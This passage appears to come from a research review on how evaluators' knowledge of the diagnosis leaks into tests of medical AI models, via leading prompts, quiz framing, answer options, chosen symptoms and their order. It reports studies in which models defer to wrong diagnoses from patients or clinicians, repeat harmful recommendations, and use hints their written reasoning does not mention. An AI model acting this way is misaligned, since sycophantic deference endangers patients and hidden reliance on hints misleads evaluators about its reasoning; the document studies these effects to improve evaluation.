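McCloskey and Zaragoza attributed part of the effect to guessing and deference, and that part matters most for a test of AI. A witness can name the right sign because the question mentioned it, without recalling any sign. Likewise, a model can answer "Addison's disease" after an operator asks about the patient's adrenal glands, without having connected the tiredness, the dizziness and the salt craving. It would give the same answer if it had connected them, and it can write a good explanation even if it hadn't. McCloskey and Zaragoza changed the test so that the suggestion could no longer supply the answer. In an AI test, a researcher can do this by giving the model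 the same case in a new session without the operator's question.

### Questioners who do not mean to lead

Loftus and her colleagues planted their suggestions on purpose. Most evaluators have no such intention, but neither did the people who questioned Clever Hans.

*Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment that Robert Rosenthal had run with rats, usually cited as Rosenthal and Fode (1963). Twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Rosenthal told six students that their rats had been bred for brightness in mazes, and told the other six to expect poor performance for genetic reasons. The supposedly bright rats did better from the beginning, and some of the supposedly dull ones would not leave the start.

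The students' reports suggest how this happened. Those with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently, and had been friendlier, more enthusiastic and less talkative. If so, the expectation changed how the rats actually performed, as well as how the students saw them. But the evidence from this experiment is thin. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a guide to research on breeding rats for maze-running, notes that the differences were small and only just statistically significant. Although the experiment used 60 rats, only 12 students held the expectations being tested.

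Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, reviewed 345 studies of experimenters' tendency to obtain the results they expect. The average effect ranged from 0.14 standard deviations in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in animal learning. The median effect was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations and 0.82 in other studies, which suggests that researchers may have published their more striking results more readily. Among studies with safeguards against cheating and recording errors, the median was 0.48.

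The results also depend on what researchers measure. In their own experiment, Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers that certain children, in fact chosen at random, were about to make unusual intellectual progress. Those children then gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. Raudenbush (1984) summarizes a later review, which found that teachers' expectations had an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations on school achievement but only 0.16 on IQ.

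In many of the early studies, experimenters asked people to rate how successful the person in a photograph looked. Rosenthal had led the experimenters to expect either high or low ratings, and the ratings tended to match, although all the experimenters read out the same instructions. Putting a screen between experimenter and participant halved the effect. In another study, recordings of the experimenters' voices influenced new participants as much as the experimenters had in person, so tone of voice was enough to convey an expectation, at least in that study. These findings are not entirely secure, because Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups run the photograph experiment with different information about the expected results and found no sign of an expectancy effect.

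### Police line-ups

In a police line-up, a witness looks at a suspect among fillers, people the police know to be innocent. The officer in charge may know which person is the suspect. Greathouse and Kovera (2009), in *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge on Eyewitness Identification*, had 234 volunteers show photographic line-ups to mock witnesses. Only some of the volunteers knew who the suspect was. The suspect was the culprit in some line-ups and innocent in others.

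Witnesses picked the suspect more often when the volunteer knew who it was, but mainly when they saw all the photographs at once and the instructions encouraged them to choose someone. With those instructions, witnesses also picked fillers less often when the volunteer was informed, so some who would otherwise have picked a filler seem to have picked the suspect instead. Greathouse and Kovera found that the ratio of guilty-suspect picks to innocent-suspect picks was twice as high when the volunteer did not know who the suspect was, which made an identification much better evidence of guilt.

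Witnesses were easiest to influence when they were willing to guess, which fits McCloskey and Zaragoza's account. The same may be true of a model choosing between five plausible diagnoses, where a small hint could move the right one from third place to first.

### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a person with a severe communication disability while that person types. By the early 1990s, many families and professionals believed the method had revealed unexpected literacy in people with autism who spoke little or not at all. The helpers generally did not think they were choosing the letters.

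Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested 12 residents of an institution whose staff considered them its most competent users of facilitated communication. The residents typed the names of everyday objects shown in pictures, with support from nine helpers. In some trials, the helper could not see the resident's picture. In others, the helper and resident each saw a picture, either the same one or a different one, and neither could see the other's.

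When the resident and the helper saw different pictures, the resident typed a correct name only for the helper's picture. If a resident saw a cup and the helper saw a key, the resident might type "key" but never "cup". When the helper did not know what the picture showed, no resident showed the unexpected literacy that the method had seemed to reveal.

If the researchers had always shown the helper and the resident the same picture, every correct answer would have looked like the resident's own work. Most tests of an AI model by an informed operator have this weakness. Both are working on the same case and the operator knows the right diagnosis, so a correct answer could have come from either. In the line-up and rat experiments, the questioner's knowledge only shifted the results, but in the picture experiment the helper supplied the whole answer. A language model writes its own reply, however,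 so there is no reason to expect operators to account for all of its success.

### How far the analogy with language models holds

In an AI test, the model receives the case and the operator's questions as text, and its answer depends on all of that text and on what it learned in training. It has not witnessed an event that it could misremember, so the argument about whether a suggestion overwrites a memory has no real counterpart.

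Models can also guess and defer, and it may be reasonable for them to do so. People who ask "Has her skin changed?" often have a reason to ask, so the question is a clue to the diagnosis. The students who read about a stop sign could also reasonably assume there had been one. So we should not expect the problem to go away as models improve, because a model that is better at drawing inferences might pick up fainter hints, though it might also be better at noticing when a hint conflicts with the patient's findings. Experiments that put suggestions into prompts can show how often models follow them.

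A text-only model cannot receive some of the cues present in the older experiments, such as a gentle hand, a head movement or an encouraging tone. The photograph experiments found an effect even though all the experimenters read out the same instructions, but an operator who only pastes in a fixed prompt has no tone of voice to add. The effect sizes in Rosenthal and Rubin's review therefore cannot be carried over to AI tests. However, an operator who writes freely to a chatbot can choose the words, which the experimenters in the photograph studies could not do.

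The most important difference is that an informed evaluator's suggestions are usually true, while those in most misinformation studies are false. The influence of a true suggestion looks like skill instead of showing up as error. The 1978 road-sign experiments included true suggestions too. In the one with 90 students, 63% chose the right sign when the question mentioned no sign, 43% when it mentioned the wrong one and 70% when it mentioned the right one. With 30 students in each group, the rise from 63% to 70% could easily be chance, but in a larger experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues also found that true information improved accuracy. Students who had received no information about the sign were down to chance level after two days, so testing only the students given true information would have overestimated how well people remember the sign. Both true and false information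 also made students more confident.

A simple calculation shows why true and false hints can have effects of different sizes. Let *p* be the share of cases that a witness or a model gets right without a hint, and let *f* be the chance that a hint decides the answer. If *f* is the same for every case, then:

Gain from true hints = *f* × (1 − *p*)

Loss from false hints = *f* × *p*

True hints can help only in cases that would otherwise be answered wrongly, and false hints can do harm only in cases that would otherwise be answered correctly. If *p* is 63% and *f* is 30%, true hints add about 11 percentage points and false hints remove about 19. The students actually gained 7 points with true hints and lost 20 with false ones, which roughly matches these estimates. For the same *f*, true hints would add 3 points for a model that solves 90% of cases unaided, but 21 points for one that solves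 30%. An informed operator can therefore raise the score more on a test made up of hard cases. In practice *f* will vary, since a model is probably easier to sway when it is unsure.

The facilitated-communication experiment suggests a way to separate the operator's contribution from the model's. A researcher could give some operators a false reference diagnosis, let them question the model as usual, and see whether its answers move towards that diagnosis. If they do, operators' knowledge of the correct diagnosis has probably been helping the model in ordinary tests too.

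## How can the wording of a prompt give a model the answer?

An operator who knows the diagnosis can give it away in the first message, before the model has answered anything. With the woman who has Addison's disease, a leading prompt could work in any of these ways:

- Naming the disease: "Could this be Addison's disease?"
- Using a specialist term: the operator writes "postural hypotension" where the woman would say she gets dizzy when she stands up.
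- Describing the case as a puzzle: "This is a published case for specialists."
- Narrowing the answers: "Is this depression, anemia or Addison's disease?"
- Choosing the prompt by its score: a researcher tries ten wordings on the test cases and reports the one that got the most right. None of the ten needs to contain a hint, because the researcher uses the answers to choose between them.

### Naming a disease

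Most experiments on prompt wording have named a wrong disease in the prompt and measured how much accuracy fell. In an early one, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that [wrong answer] is the correct answer" to 1,273 medical exam questions, and all six models became less accurate.

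*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* turned 1,273 cases from the US medical licensing exam into conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the patient for three rounds, and then the tested model chose one of four answers. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, kept returning to it and emphasized the facts that supported it, but the conversation still included the facts against it.

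GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 64.0% with the neutral patient to 25.0% with the biased one, the same as guessing. GPT-4o's fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. Depending on the model, between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% expected if errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong answers. When o1-mini, a model designed for step-by-step reasoning, read GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations with the biased patient and gave the final answer, accuracy rose to 63.7%, so the conversations still contained the necessary facts. A patient this insistent is a much stronger influence than a hint from an operator. The six models were also already old when the study appeared.

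The supposed source of a suggestion can also affect a model's accuracy. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 1,035 cases piece by piece and asked for a diagnosis, then presented a wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbors without medical training. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the opinion was attributed to clinicians. The two prompts also differed in other wording, but when the researchers changed only the source, GPT-5-mini still scored lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbors (71.8%).

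Prompt wording also affects newer models. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3, on 200 dental radiology cases with their extra reasoning features switched off. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% with a neutral prompt, and from 28.5% to 44.0% when one sentence attributed a wrong diagnosis to a radiologist.

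### Does a right suggestion help as much as a wrong one hurts?

An evaluator who knows the diagnosis will usually suggest the correct one, so these losses are relevant to evaluator hindsight only if correct suggestions produce comparable gains. A few experiments have tested both correct and incorrect suggestions.

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some prompts mentioned the right answer, as in "Is it distance decay?", some mentioned only wrong answers, and some mentioned none. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, got 68% right without a suggestion. Mentioning the right answer raised this by up to 14.7 points, and mentioning wrong answers lowered it by up to 15. For GPT-4o, the gap between the worst and best prompts was about 8 points.

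The gain and loss were equal, which is surprising. By the same calculation as for the road-sign students, a model that is right 68% of the time should lose about twice as much from wrong hints as it gains from right ones. For the two to be equal, right hints must have corrected roughly 46% of the answers the model would have got wrong, while wrong hints changed only 22% of those it would have got right. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models followed a suggestion more often when their own first answer had been wrong.

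Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, added right and wrong answers to mathematics and logic problems that had no answer options. They attributed the answer to a professor or presented it as leaked data, and sometimes gave it as a sum to work out. Averaged over these versions, some of the results were:

| Problems and model | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
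| Logic, GPT-4o | 34% | 62% | 34% |
| Logic, Gemini 2 Flash | 41% | 82% | 34% |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4o | 18% | 42% | 15% |
| Hard arithmetic, Gemini 2 Flash | 68% | 87% | 45% |

Right hints raised GPT-4o's score on the logic problems by 28 points, but a researcher who tested only wrong hints would have found no effect. Right hints generally helped most where the model was weakest. Gemini solved most of the arithmetic problems unaided, and on those problems wrong hints lowered its score more than right hints raised it.

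The models' written reasoning often gave no sign that they had used the hint. When the prompt stated a professor's correct answer to a competition problem, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 18% to 48%, but the hint appeared in its reasoning only 4% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a leak just because the model's explanation seems sensible.

The closest medical evidence comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each model listed possible diagnoses, either from the case alone or after also reading a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than from the case alone. When the researchers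 removed the correct diagnosis from the list and substituted poor next steps, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often than from the case alone.

These two conditions are not exact opposites, because deleting the right diagnosis is different from arguing for a wrong one. The models could also have improved by copying the list, even though the prompt told them to analyze the case independently. Lopez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models copied or reasoned better.

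A second experiment by the same team is a better comparison. Each model first committed to one diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-5 without extended reasoning switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one 86% of the time, and from the right one to a wrong one 46% of the time. At those rates, if it began with half its cases right, the clinician's right arguments would raise its accuracy by 43 percentage points and the wrong ones would lower it by 23. At its highest reasoning setting, the rates were 26% and 6%. GPT-4o nearly always gave in, whether the clinician was right or wrong. The experiment included only conversations in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis as a possibility, which probably made the model easier to persuade.

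Right suggestions raise scores, but the loss from a wrong suggestion is a poor estimate of the gain from a right one. On hard cases, the gain is probably larger than the loss. No published experiment seems to have run the simplest test of this for diagnosis, which would add either "Could this be Addison's disease?" or "Could this be depression?" to the same open-ended case and compare both with the case alone. Fang and colleagues came close, but never named the right diagnosis by itself. When their prompt named both the right and the wrong diagnosis without favoring either, GPT-5-mini scored 82.9%, compared with 59.4% when it named only the wrong one and about 76% with no suggestion. They think naming both may have helped because recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one.

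All these experiments named an answer outright. They provide little evidence about fainter hints, such as asking which hormonal disorder a patient has.

### Repeating a clinician's harmful recommendations

Lopez and colleagues also measured how often models repeated bad advice. They wrote next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly propose, and physicians rated how much harm each could do. This left 246 harmful recommendations, which the models read as part of the clinician's input. In 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal recommendations at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

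A model may repeat a recommendation without copying it, because it might have proposed the same step unprompted. The overlap between Gemini 3 Pro's recommendations and the harmful ones rose by at most half a percentage point after it read the clinician's input. For GPT-4o the overlap rose by 34 points, so the clinician's text clearly influenced GPT-4o.

Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs removed much of the harm. On average across all models, the models then repeated 5.3% of the potentially fatal recommendations, down from 32.1%, and 9.7% of the severely harmful ones, down from 41.0%. The filter kept 73% of the helpful recommendations.

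The researchers also warned three of the models, either by describing the clinician as inexperienced or by having the clinician say, "I am not confident in my reasoning." With these warnings, the models repeated mildly and moderately harmful advice more than 60% less often, but the warnings had less effect on the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal recommendations without a warning, and between 37% and 52% with one.

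The warnings did not reduce the benefit of seeing the right diagnosis. This is good for a doctor who wants help, but it means that an evaluator has to remove a correct hint from the prompt, because adding "I may be wrong about this" won't cancel it out.

### Telling the model that the case is a puzzle

Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, gave two models the patient histories and image captions from 150 consecutive cases in a weekly neuroradiology quiz. They gave each model every case twice, once with only this information and once with an added explanation that the cases were quizzes meant to share knowledge of rare diseases and that "common diseases are less likely to be asked."

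| Model and measure | Without the quiz sentences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first diagnosis correct | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, correct diagnosis in top three | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first diagnosis correct | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct diagnosis in top three | 48.7% | 53.3% |

Only the second and third of these gains were statistically significant, but the same group later found a similar effect in a larger set of cases. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from another radiology quiz. Its three answers included the correct diagnosis 64.9% of the time with no context, 70.2% when the prompt described the case as a quiz, and 59.9% when the prompt described a visit to a primary care clinic.

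The quiz sentences probably work by changing the model's estimate of how common each disease is. Suppose depression is 1,000 times as common as Addison's disease among a clinic's patients, and one woman's findings are 100 times as probable with Addison's as with depression. She is still ten times as likely to have depression as Addison's. But if a quiz editor picks the two diseases equally often, the same findings make Addison's 100 times as likely as depression.

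Writing these sentences requires knowing what kind of answers the collection contains, though not the answer to any particular case. Asari and colleagues argue that radiologists who take the quiz know this too, so withholding it puts the model at a disadvantage. That's a good reason to include the sentences when comparing a model with radiologists on a quiz, but it makes the score a worse guide to how the model would do in a clinic, where common diseases make up more of the cases. In one case, both models had listed the correct diagnosis, a loss of blood supply to the optic nerve after surgery, but missed it once the prompt said it was a quiz.

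### Narrowing the answer options

Multiple-choice questions always contain the right answer. Across the 1,035 cases in *ROUNDS*, the seven models averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them. On a public set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%.

Guessing explains some of this difference. A model that can answer 57% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 68%, and that increase is roughly half of the difference. The scoring also differed. A free-text diagnosis that matched none of the original options counted as wrong, even if it was clinically reasonable.

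The effect of giving a model answer options also depends on the test. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) found that options raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 59.9% to 82.1% on 949 exam questions about diagnosis, but only from 19.3% to 23.2% on 921 harder ones.

Test builders know that multiple choice makes a test easier, and readers can see when a test uses it. An operator who asks a chatbot "Is it depression or Addison's?" is also asking a multiple-choice question, but may then report the answer as if the model had suggested Addison's without the hint.

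### Specialist terms and tidier wording

Patients and doctors describe the same symptoms differently. Doctors call passing unusually large amounts of urine polyuria, but *Best practices for the collection and analysis of patient experience data* gives an example of a patient who describes having to drink and pee a lot. A specialist term can also add information. "Postural hypotension" means that blood pressure drops when a person stands up, so using it in place of "I get dizzy when I stand up" implies that someone has measured the patient's blood pressure.

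It's uncertain how much such terms raise scores. The simulated patient in the three-round consultations used phrases like "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, but they didn't test plainer wording for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what difference it made.

Correct specialist detail in a prompt doesn't always help a model. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* tested two models on images of skin conditions, with prompts that gave the patient's skin type correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Across 5,248 answers, neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, although the estimated effects were in the expected directions. The images already showed the skin, and a skin type narrows down the diagnosis much less than a term like "postural hypotension."

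The main experiment in *Green Shielding* measured how tidying up a patient's message affects the diagnoses that models suggest. Li and colleagues collected 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each one as a short, neutral, third-person description, removing the patient's guesses, irrelevant details and expressions of fear while keeping the medical facts. Five other models or model versions then listed possible diagnoses for both the original and the rewritten message.

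The rewritten messages produced shorter lists, with a larger share of plausible diagnoses. But the lists left out more of the most likely diagnoses and more of the dangerous ones a doctor would want to rule out. Removing only the guesses and irrelevant details had little effect, while changing the format and tone had more.

Nobody had confirmed these patients' diagnoses, so hindsight could not have guided the rewriting. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of neutral wording, which had both benefits and drawbacks. Three language models decided which diagnoses belonged in each category. When two clinicians checked 50 cases, they agreed that at least one dangerous diagnosis was missing in 10 of them, so the results for dangerous diagnoses are less certain.

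An evaluator who rewrites a patient's message in clinical language is no longer testing what a chatbot would have told that patient, even if the new wording doesn't favor any diagnosis.

### Choosing the prompt by its score

Prompts that look equally reasonable can produce quite different scores. With the biased patient, GPT-4o scored 73.8% with the ordinary instructions, 70.9% when told to separate objective from subjective information step by step, and 78.6% when told to consider all relevant medical aspects. The best prompt also depended on the model. A warning about the patient's bias raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 7.8 points and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 2.5 points.

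If a researcher tries several prompts on the test cases and reports only the best score, part of that prompt's lead may be luck. Suppose five prompts would each solve half of all possible cases. On a test of 100 cases, their scores will typically vary by about 5 points either way. If these variations are independent, the best of the five will score about 56% on average, 6 points above its true accuracy. The real excess would usually be smaller, because a case that is hard with one prompt tends to be hard with the others. It would also be smaller on a test of 1,273 cases, so luck probably explains little of the differences between GPT-4o's scores.

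A researcher can also affect which side appears more accurate by choosing how to measure accuracy. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* compared several prompts with human experts. The experts' first diagnosis was right 61% of the time, and the model's was right 55% of the time when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. When a correct answer among any of three diagnoses counted, the model scored 82% with that prompt and the experts scored 76%. The researchers reported both comparisons and found no overall difference in accuracy, but someone who reported only the second could have claimed that the AI was more accurate.

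The usual way to keep luck from inflating a prompt's score is to choose the prompt on one set of cases and report its score on another. But this doesn't make the prompt suitable for a different setting. Telling a model that rare diseases are likely would probably raise its scores on both halves of a quiz collection without improving its diagnoses of patients in a clinic.

### Words that predict the answer in benchmark questions

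Test questions can also contain hints before any operator sees them. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such hints in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks covering subjects such as logic, law and moral judgment. They trained simple statistical programs to predict the correct option, mostly from the single words and pairs of neighboring words in each question. These programs could not reason about law or logic, but on questions kept out of their training they did clearly better than chance on several benchmarks and no better than chance on others.

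Language models did not do noticeably better on the benchmarks with predictable answers, so the word-based programs' success was not simply a result of those tests being easy. Some language models did better on the questions that the programs got right, which suggests these models may use the same cues. But the pattern was inconsistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call this part of their evidence inconclusive.

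Question writers who know the answer could leave clues to it in their wording without meaning to. Someone who needs a false statement may add "not" to a true one, and after a few hundred questions "not" will predict "false". Earlier researchers found that "not" helped predict the answers in a benchmark of arguments, and that BERT, an early language model, had learned to use it.

Wording can also predict the answer for other reasons. A program that builds questions from templates may use some phrases more often with one answer than another. In a small benchmark, a word can match an answer by chance. Some words predict the answer legitimately, because they carry the information the question is about.

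That last possibility makes word cues harder to identify in medical vignettes, which none of the 19 benchmarks contained. The word "salt" ought to predict Addison's disease, since people with the disease often crave salt. A word is more likely to be a trace of hindsight if it appears more often in vignettes about Addison's than in what patients with the disease say before their diagnosis. "Bronzed" might be such a word. To find these words, a researcher would need records of what patients said at their first visits.

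## How do the choice and order of symptoms give a diagnosis away?

Even if an evaluator replaced every suggestive word in a vignette with the patient's own, the choice of details could still give the diagnosis away. For the woman with Addison's disease, a vignette could mention the salt craving and leave out the stressful job. Every sentence would be true, but the diagnosis would be much easier to see than it was for the doctors who heard the whole story.

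### How leaving facts out changes the answer

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a patient has either diagnosis A or diagnosis B, and B is nine times as common among similar patients. The odds of A are then 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

The patient's full record contains eight findings. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under A than under B. Three findings have a likelihood ratio of 4, so they favor A. The other five have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, so each slightly favors B. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of every finding:

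Odds of A from the full record = 1/9 × 4³ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.55

That is a probability of about 36%, so B is still the better answer. Now suppose that someone who knows the patient has A writes a summary. They keep all three findings that favor A, but only one of the five that favor B:

Odds of A from the summary = 1/9 × 4³ × 0.6 ≈ 4.27

The probability of A is now about 81%. A model that reasoned perfectly would incorrectly answer B from the full record and correctly answer A from the summary, so its score would improve even though its reasoning had not.

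None of the omissions looks important by itself:

| Findings favoring B that the writer leaves out | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| One | 48% |
| Two | 61% |
| Three | 72% |
| Four | 81% |

A writer who knows the diagnosis may honestly think these findings are irrelevant, just as Fischhoff's students thought a fact mattered more when it fitted the outcome they had read about.

The calculation treats the missing findings as unknown. If the model treats them as absent instead, the probability of A rises above 81%, because those findings are more common with B.

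The calculation also assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that among patients with the same diagnosis, having one finding makes the others neither more nor less likely. Real symptoms often occur together. If the five findings that favor B always occurred together, they would count as a single finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.6. The full record would then also give 81%, so leaving out four of them would change nothing. Omissions therefore matter most when the missing facts are separate pieces of evidence.

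### What one well-chosen fact can do

In real cases, a single fact can make much of the difference to whether a model gets the diagnosis right. Ling compared facts that a model requested with facts picked in retrospect. In 140 of the cases, the model could make up to twelve requests, which produced about six different facts on average, and it got 47.9% of the diagnoses right. With only one fact picked in retrospect, it got 57.1% right.

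In one of these cases, a 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. The answers to the model's questions were that the swelling was getting worse, the end joint was tender and an X-ray showed swollen soft tissue. The model suggested an infection. When given the whole case, it put two other facts first: the finger had caught in another player's jersey, and the man could not bend the end joint. From those two facts, it correctly diagnosed a torn tendon, known as jersey finger.

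Ling also added single facts to cases the model still got wrong. In the 33 cases suitable for testing at every stage, adding the fact ranked first in retrospect corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case.

A vignette that mentions the jersey may be fair, since most doctors would have asked the man how he hurt his finger. It would be unfair if the fact had come out only because someone already suspected the diagnosis, as might happen with a question about salt. A finished case file often doesn't show which of these happened.

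### Does the order matter?

The order of symptoms affects doctors' judgments, though by Bayes' rule it shouldn't matter whether the salt craving comes first or twelfth, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent family physicians a short case about a young woman with painful urination, and 315 returned usable answers. Her history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not.

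After reading only the patient's main complaint, the physicians put the probability of infection at about 68%. One group then read the history and examination before the laboratory results and ended with an average estimate of 50.9%. The other group read the laboratory results first and ended at 59.1%. Physicians therefore gave the history and examination more weight when they read them last. One extra finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 would make about the same difference.

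Two earlier experiments also found that later information counted for more. In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1995), physicians considered a patient's past illnesses much less significant when they read about them first rather than last, and the two groups differed markedly on the most likely diagnosis. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (Chapman, Bergus and Elstein, 1996), physicians read about a patient with a temporary neurological problem, a normal brain scan and a history of lung cancer. They thought a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply was less likely when the lung cancer came last. Experienced physicians showed the effect too, as did those who gave only one estimate at the end. Each of the three experiments used a single written case, so the effect may be larger or smaller with other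 cases.

Language models can also give different answers when the same facts come in a different order. Ling gave a model six facts about each of 100 cases, one at a time, and asked for a diagnosis after each fact. Of these diagnoses, 70.3% were right when the most useful fact came first, compared with 44.3% when the order was reversed.

This 26-point difference is an average over six stages. At the first five, the model had different facts depending on the order, and at the sixth it had the same facts either way. The experiment shows that a model reaches the right answer sooner when the decisive facts come first, but not that it would score 26 points higher on a complete vignette.

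Ling also reordered the facts the model had obtained by asking. Putting the most useful ones first raised the same kind of average from 34.3% to 43.7%. Replacing them with facts chosen in retrospect raised it by another 26.7 points, so choosing better facts helped much more than reordering the old ones.

In one case, though, order seems to have mattered even when the facts were the same. A woman had a long-standing lump on her shin, and the model had three facts about it: where it was, that it didn't hurt and that shaving irritated it. The model missed the diagnosis, a harmless skin growth called a dermatofibroma, when the facts came in their original order, but got it right when they came in a different order. This could have been chance, since a model's answer can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

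*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested the effect of order more broadly by shuffling the evidence that models received up to a chosen point in each case and keeping everything after that point the same. Shuffling changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. But some runs ended early, so the model had not seen the same evidence in both versions. When both runs in a pair reached the chosen point, their outcomes still differed 6.2% to 20.6% of the time for all models but one. Because the shuffles were random, the experiment shows that order can change a diagnosis but not which order works best.

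Putting striking facts first can even make models less accurate. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice cases in pieces and told them to wait until they had enough information before answering. The models still gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two pieces. Early laboratory results were especially likely to trigger a premature answer, and holding those results back prevented accuracy losses of up to 23.3%.

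These early mistakes usually mattered less once a strong model had seen the whole case. On 600 exam cases, GPT-5-mini was right 76.5% of the time in its first answers and 94.8% of the time after the last piece, almost the same as the 95.5% it scored when it read each case all at once.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) likewise found that, in most comparisons, collecting the necessary facts predicted accuracy better than collecting them in the right order. Models still generally did better when they followed the order of clinical diagnostic pathways.

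Order also affects reasoning outside medicine, though not always in the same direction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from a general statement that has exceptions, such as "birds fly", and a statement about a particular case. On one type of problem, Code Llama 13B's accuracy rose from 0% to about 80% when the particular statement came first, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced certain humanlike errors in most of the models it tested.

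According to *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), earlier work found that models do best when the premises come in the order the reasoning uses them. That would explain why no single rule, such as putting the most important fact first, works for every problem. But *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes models that solve a mathematical task whatever the order of the premises, although their internal representations still vary with the order.

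Putting the decisive findings first probably helps a model that may answer before it has read everything. For a model that reads the complete vignette before answering, the experiments don't show whether there is a gain or give a reliable estimate of its size. The physicians gave more weight to what they read last, so the same order could favor one side when a model is compared with doctors. Test builders could check for this by giving both sides each case in several random orders.

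### How clinicians write vignettes

In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) propose a reporting framework called SCARF and criticize how test builders obtain their cases. Many vignettes come from medical textbooks. Clinicians write most of them after they have the diagnosis, test results and examination findings, none of which a patient would have when first describing the problem.

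The best-known set contains 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues published in 2015 to test symptom checkers, apps that suggest possible causes of symptoms or how urgently someone needs care. One describes a 30-year-old man with a painful, swollen eye. He has had no injury, crusting or change in vision, has no allergies and has used no new soaps or lotions. On examination, the redness and tenderness are in the middle of his lower eyelid, near the edge.

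The details fit a stye. A real patient would probably mention the pain and swelling, but he would be unlikely to volunteer that he hadn't changed his soap. That detail helps to identify the stye because it makes an allergic reaction less likely. A good doctor could have learned it by asking, without knowing the diagnosis, but an app that receives this vignette gets the answers without having to choose the questions.

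Researchers who reuse vignettes may add details to them. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022), two physicians expanded the 45 vignettes with information they expected to matter for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. The correct answers were already fixed, but the additions don't seem to have given them away, because the apps' median accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% for the apps in the 2015 study.

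Language models now write some vignettes from hospital records. Zhu and colleagues found that summaries written this way were easier to diagnose than records made on arrival. Rewriting the arrival records in the style of the summaries raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of the summaries' advantage came from their content rather than their style.

A simple program that counted words in the discharge histories identified the correct group of diagnoses 55.9% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a program that read all the real examination results. In the researchers' tests, the most informative words included "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" (passing gas) for a blocked intestine. But patients may have mentioned these things on arrival, so the words aren't proof of hindsight.

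### Vignettes in patients' own words

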